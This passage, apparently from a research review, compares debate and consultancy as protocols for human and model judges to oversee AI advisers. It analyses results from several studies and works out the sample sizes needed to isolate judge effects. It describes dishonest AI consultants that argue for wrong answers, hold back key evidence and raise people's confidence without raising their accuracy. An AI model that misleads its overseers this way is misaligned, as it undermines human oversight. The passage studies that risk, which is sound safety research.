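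Only Claude Sonnet 4 judged consultancies as well as debates, so the two protocols can't be compared for the other models. In consultancies, its accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041). Its final accuracy was 2.4 points higher with debate, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 11, which is compatible with no gap or with one as large as the gap for human judges on stories.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, deciding by majority vote, improved only from 50.5% accuracy before the debate to 53.8% after it when the judges had been given general beliefs to start from. Panels of seven did no better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels drawn from five different models and given varied demographic profiles, but not in panels of seven copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

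### When a model judge predicts how people will do

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites human and model experiments together as evidence that debate beats consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Combining them is reasonable for questions about a hidden text, because debate beat consultancy both with model judges and with Khan and colleagues' human annotators. It also did so when GPT-4 judged the New York University transcripts of human advisers. Model judges were a much less reliable guide to the size of debate's advantage.

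The ranking itself did not hold when the model judges were assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues wanted models that started out mistaken, as many of their human judges had, so they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about each technology.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93.4% | 75.0% | +18 |
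| Wrong | 8.1% | 21.0% | −13 |
| Both | 50.8% | 48.0% | +3 |

The effect of the protocol reversed direction depending on the kind of judge, so the average gap of 3 points doesn't describe either kind. People with the wrong belief had done about 10 points better with debate, although that estimate was uncertain.

A judge will score 50% if it always believes the consultant, whatever it thought beforehand. If it never gives up its initial belief, it will score close to 100% when that belief is right and close to 0% when it is wrong. Consultancy moved Claude Sonnet 4's score towards 50% whether its initial belief was right or wrong. Debate left the model slightly more attached to the belief in its instructions, because one of the two advisers always argued for that belief.

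However, instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for using a judge who actually holds it. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see the force of an argument, as a person might. Other models reacted differently. When given the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

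Consultancy also raised people's confidence but lowered the model's. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly. The confidence of Claude Sonnet 4, without an assigned belief, fell from 85 to 81. A test with this model as the judge would not have revealed the risk that a lone consultant makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

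Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate their human judges more closely by giving GPT-4o the age, sex, education, politics, type of residence and COVID-19 views of the people in their study. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. The people scored 70.1%, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 for people.

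The personas made GPT-4o more accurate than the people it was supposed to represent. This is useful for supervising AI, but it suggests that GPT-4o with personas would predict human verdicts poorly, because a faithful imitation of people who are right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time.

The agreement rates support the same conclusion for debates. Rahman and colleagues reran each case that a person had judged with GPT-4o as the judge, and its verdicts matched people's in 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on 58% of cases if their errors were unrelated, so agreement without a persona was about 10 percentage points above that baseline. If one judge is right 78% of the time and the other 70%, the baseline rises to 61%, so agreement with the persona was only about 5 points above it.

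In consultancies, personas did raise GPT-4o's agreement with people's verdicts, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Agreement without personas was barely better than chance, so even a precise measure of the model's accuracy in consultancies would give little idea of which consultants would fool a person.

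## How to tell a judge effect from a study effect

Researchers have measured human accuracy under debate and consultancy several times, but when the judges changed, the advisers, rules or questions usually changed too. Comparing the main results therefore can't show how much the choice of judges mattered. Judges at New York University and Khan and colleagues' annotators were both 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the true gaps could still differ by 11 points. An experiment could isolate the effect of the judges, but it would need more than 2,000 judgements, made by dozens of people in each group.

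### What changed along with the judges

Judges were right in about 71% of the single-turn debates of 2022 and 84% of the debates between people in 2023. The later judges were mostly experienced debaters, so it is tempting to credit them with the improvement. Michael and colleagues warn that the two sets of accuracies are not comparable, because their judges couldn't read the story and they sampled *QuALITY* slightly differently. A good deal else varied across the human experiments:

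| | Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Freelance writers | Students and researchers; GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Judge's access to the text | Whole story, for 90 seconds or up to five minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only | No hidden text |
| Judge's questions | None | Every round | After the first two rounds, in interactive sessions | In consultancies only |
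| Length | One or two turns | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds, 900 words in total | Three rounds, 100 words a turn |
| Incentives and feedback | Bonus for correct answers | Leaderboard; correct answer after every session | Hourly pay; no answers after the training week | Payment for one session, with no earlier sessions to learn from |
| Question set | Hard *QuALITY* questions | Hard *QuALITY* questions that need more than a sentence or two of the story | Hard *QuALITY* questions that every unhurried reader got right and found unambiguous | 100 questions about ten technologies |

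At least six things besides the judges could have caused the rise from 71% to 84%. The judges could account for all 13 points or for none. They could even have been worse than the freelancers, if the rest of the set-up added more than 13 points.

Comparing the gap between debate and consultancy, instead of the accuracies themselves, helps because anything that raises accuracy equally under both protocols cancels out. The effect of clearer questions may nearly cancel out, but other changes, such as more skilled advisers, affect the two protocols differently. Khan and colleagues' 78% for consultancy also partly reflects the questions GPT-4-Turbo asked in place of the judge in the static sessions. A gap measured against open consultancy, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, isn't comparable with one measured against a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time.

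### Two gaps of 10 points

The New York University judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Khan and colleagues report 161 errors in 953 judgements, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. Those figures imply about 487 debates and 466 consultancies.

If judgements are independent, an accuracy *p* measured on *n* of them has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The difference between the two gaps involves four accuracies, so its standard error is

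√(0.84 × 0.16/154 + 0.74 × 0.26/96 + 0.88 × 0.12/487 + 0.78 × 0.22/466) ≈ 0.059

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±11.5 points around the observed difference of zero, so the true gap could be, for example, 4 points for the New York University judges and 14 for the annotators.

The New York University study contributes more than 80% of this variance. Even if Khan and colleagues had collected a million judgements, the interval would still be ±10.5 points. The true gaps would have to differ by about 16 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If debate had a 10-point lead with one group and no lead with the other, two studies of this size would miss the difference more than half the time.

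Larger studies would narrow the interval but wouldn't separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the advisers. The advisers were people in one study and language models in the other, so the gaps could be equal because the judges had no effect or because an opposite effect of the advisers cancelled out the judges' effect.

### Testing two groups in one study

Rahman and colleagues avoided many of these confounds by giving mainstream and sceptical judges the same adviser, rules and pool of claims. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant only among the mainstream judges. But showing that the gap between the two methods differed by group requires an interaction test, which compares the groups' gaps directly.

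Rahman and colleagues used odds to test whether debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics. Among mainstream judges, the odds of a correct verdict were 71.1/28.9 = 2.46 after debate and 55.9/44.1 = 1.27 after consultancy, so debate multiplied them by 1.94. Among sceptics, debate multiplied the odds by 1.24, which makes the ratio between the two groups about 1.57. In their model, which also adjusted for individual differences and experience with language models, the ratio was 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74. That interval includes both an equal benefit for the two groups (a ratio of 1) and a benefit more than twice as large for mainstream judges.

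Researchers should decide before they see the data whether to compare odds or percentage points, because the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one group scores 75% in debate and 65% in consultancy, and another scores 95% and 90%. Debate helps the first group more in percentage points (10 versus 5), but it helps the second more in odds (a factor of 2.1 versus 1.6). Percentage points are better for estimating how many wrong answers judges will accept.

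### An experiment that isolates the judges

A better test would take two or more groups through both protocols with identical material. One group could be university debaters and the other general annotators. For each question, the researchers would prepare a debate, a consultancy with an honest consultant and a consultancy with a dishonest one. Both groups would read the same transcripts. Each judge would see a question only once, with chance deciding the protocol. A Latin square like Khan and colleagues' would keep the numbers even. The result of interest is

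(debate accuracy − consultancy accuracy) in group A − (debate accuracy − consultancy accuracy) in group B

Neither group could have had better advisers or easier questions, because both read the same words.

The researchers would need to fix the screening rules in advance and apply them before anyone judges a transcript that counts. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both dropped some people who had already judged, which could have affected the gap. Including applicants who fail the screening as a third group would show whether debate also works for people researchers normally exclude.

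Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be debate-team students. The experiment would therefore show whether choosing students over annotators changes the gap, but not whether debating practice is the reason, since the groups also differ in age and education. Researchers can test whether training, pay and feedback matter by assigning them at random within one group.

Studies need to report a separate result for each group of judges. In an experiment with AI judges, Jiang and colleagues kept the same two advisers and changed the judge model. Their collaborative protocol beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. The average difference is almost zero, so reporting only the average would have made the protocols look equal. The reversal is based on only one pair of advisers, because Jiang and colleagues left out a second pair for which the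 judges' ability hardly varied.

### What fixed transcripts leave out

A judge who reads a finished transcript can't ask questions or decide when to stop, which is much of a judge's job in consultancy. Judges often fail to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, but Michael and colleagues describe cases in which careful questioning brought it out. If debaters are better questioners than annotators, fixed transcripts would hide that advantage, and the experiment could find equal gaps for the two groups even if the gaps would differ in live sessions.

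The loss may be smaller in debate, where Khan and colleagues' annotators did equally well with and without a chance to comment. But Michael and colleagues' pilots suggest it isn't always negligible. When the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop, debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point, and nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong a case they had made.

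Transcripts from live sessions can also reveal the first judge's verdict, so Khan and colleagues deleted the judge's last message when they trained a model on the New York University debates.

Researchers could measure judges' questioning and reading skills separately. Debaters and annotators would each question the same AI advisers live. New judges from both groups would then read both sets of transcripts, with any remarks that revealed a verdict removed. If both groups did better on the transcripts with the debaters' questions, the debaters would be the better questioners. Debaters would be the better readers if they did better than annotators on identical transcripts.

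### How many judgements it would take

Call each combination of a group and a protocol a cell, so that two groups and two protocols make four cells. Suppose debate leads by 85% to 75% in one group, while both protocols score 75% in the other. The number of independent judgements needed in each cell is

*n* = 2.8² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the gaps. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The sum over the cells is 0.1275 + 3 × 0.1875 = 0.69 and *d* is 0.10, so *n* is about 540.

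If the gap only halves, with the second group scoring 75% and 70%, *d* falls to 0.05. Because the formula squares *d*, *n* rises to about 2,230.

| What the researchers want to show | Group A, debate and consultancy | Group B, debate and consultancy | Judgements per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10-point gap vanishes | 85%, 75% | 75%, 75% | 540 | 2,160 |
| The 10-point gap halves | 85%, 75% | 75%, 70% | 2,230 | 8,920 |
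| The gaps are equal to within 5 points | 85%, 75% | 85%, 75% | 2,650 | 10,600 |

The last row is for researchers who want to show that the judges make little difference. They need the whole 95% interval to lie between −5 and +5 points, so 3.24 replaces 2.8 in the formula. A non-significant result isn't enough, since a small study would produce one anyway.

Detecting a 10-point gap between debate and consultancy in one group of judges takes only about 250 judgements per protocol, or 500 in total. An experiment can therefore be easily large enough to show that debate beats consultancy, but far too small to show whether debate's advantage depends on the judges.

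Carro and colleagues planned for an interaction between protocol and prior belief, and calculated that 20 people per cell would be enough to detect what statisticians conventionally call a medium effect. For right-or-wrong verdicts in a two-by-two comparison, an effect of that size means that the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy differs by 40 to 50 percentage points between the two prior-belief groups. Their debate and consultancy cells held 32 to 48 people each, which leaves an interval of about ±29 points around the estimated difference between the gaps.

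Collecting 2,160 or even 8,920 human judgements is feasible. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 across all phases of their project. Judgements in Rahman and colleagues' study took an average of 11 minutes each. At that rate, 2,160 judgements would take about 400 hours and 8,920 would take about 1,640. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, judging would cost roughly $14,000 for the smaller number and $57,000 for the larger.

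### Why a few judges or questions are not enough

All of these figures are calculated as if each judgement came from a new person answering a new question. Real experiments reuse both people and questions, so each additional judgement adds less information than the figures imply.

Some judges gain more from debate than others. Michael and colleagues' mixed-effects estimates imply that, with human advisers, individual judges' gaps vary with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. A small group may happen to include several people who do unusually well with debates. Giving them more transcripts would measure those people more precisely, but it would reveal little about other members of the population. With *J* judges in each group, this adds about 2 × 0.10²/*J* to the variance of the difference between the gaps. The 540 judgements per cell needed to detect a vanishing gap then become:

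| Judges in each group | Judgements per cell | Judgements by each judge under each protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 640 | 6 |
| 50 | 790 | 16 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 15 or fewer | No number is enough | Not applicable |

The New York University study had 19 judges and Khan and colleagues had 21, so groups of the usual size would be close to the limit. The table assumes that everyone judges under both protocols, so differences in general skill largely cancel out. If each person used only one protocol, these differences would add to the uncertainty.

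Questions cause the same trouble. A question's difficulty mostly cancels out when both groups judge it under both protocols, but a question may suit one group under one protocol. A debate that turns on a point of logic, for instance, might be easy for debaters and baffling for annotators. If each question receives *m* judgements per cell, and these have a remaining correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

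1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If judgements on the same question had a correlation of 0.05, an invented figure, detecting the vanishing gap would take about 1,200 judgements per cell with 47 questions, the number of questions in Khan and colleagues' main test. With 270 questions, it would take about 570. Reusing judges would raise both totals further. Adding questions is usually better than collecting more verdicts on the same ones, especially when transcripts are fixed, because one badly argued debate then affects everyone who reads it.

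Psychologists face this problem whenever a sample of people responds to a sample of words or pictures. Traditional analyses treat only the people as a random sample. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) warns that this can seriously bias the results and sets out models that treat both as random samples. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that conventional sample-size calculations give the wrong answers for such experiments.

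Michael and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between judges but not between questions, and so did Rahman and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues' interaction test therefore applies most directly to their own 121 claims about COVID-19, and their interval understates the uncertainty about other claims. Michael and colleagues checked separately whether verdicts on the same story or question tended to agree, and found little sign of it. But they averaged fewer than two sessions per question in every condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect.
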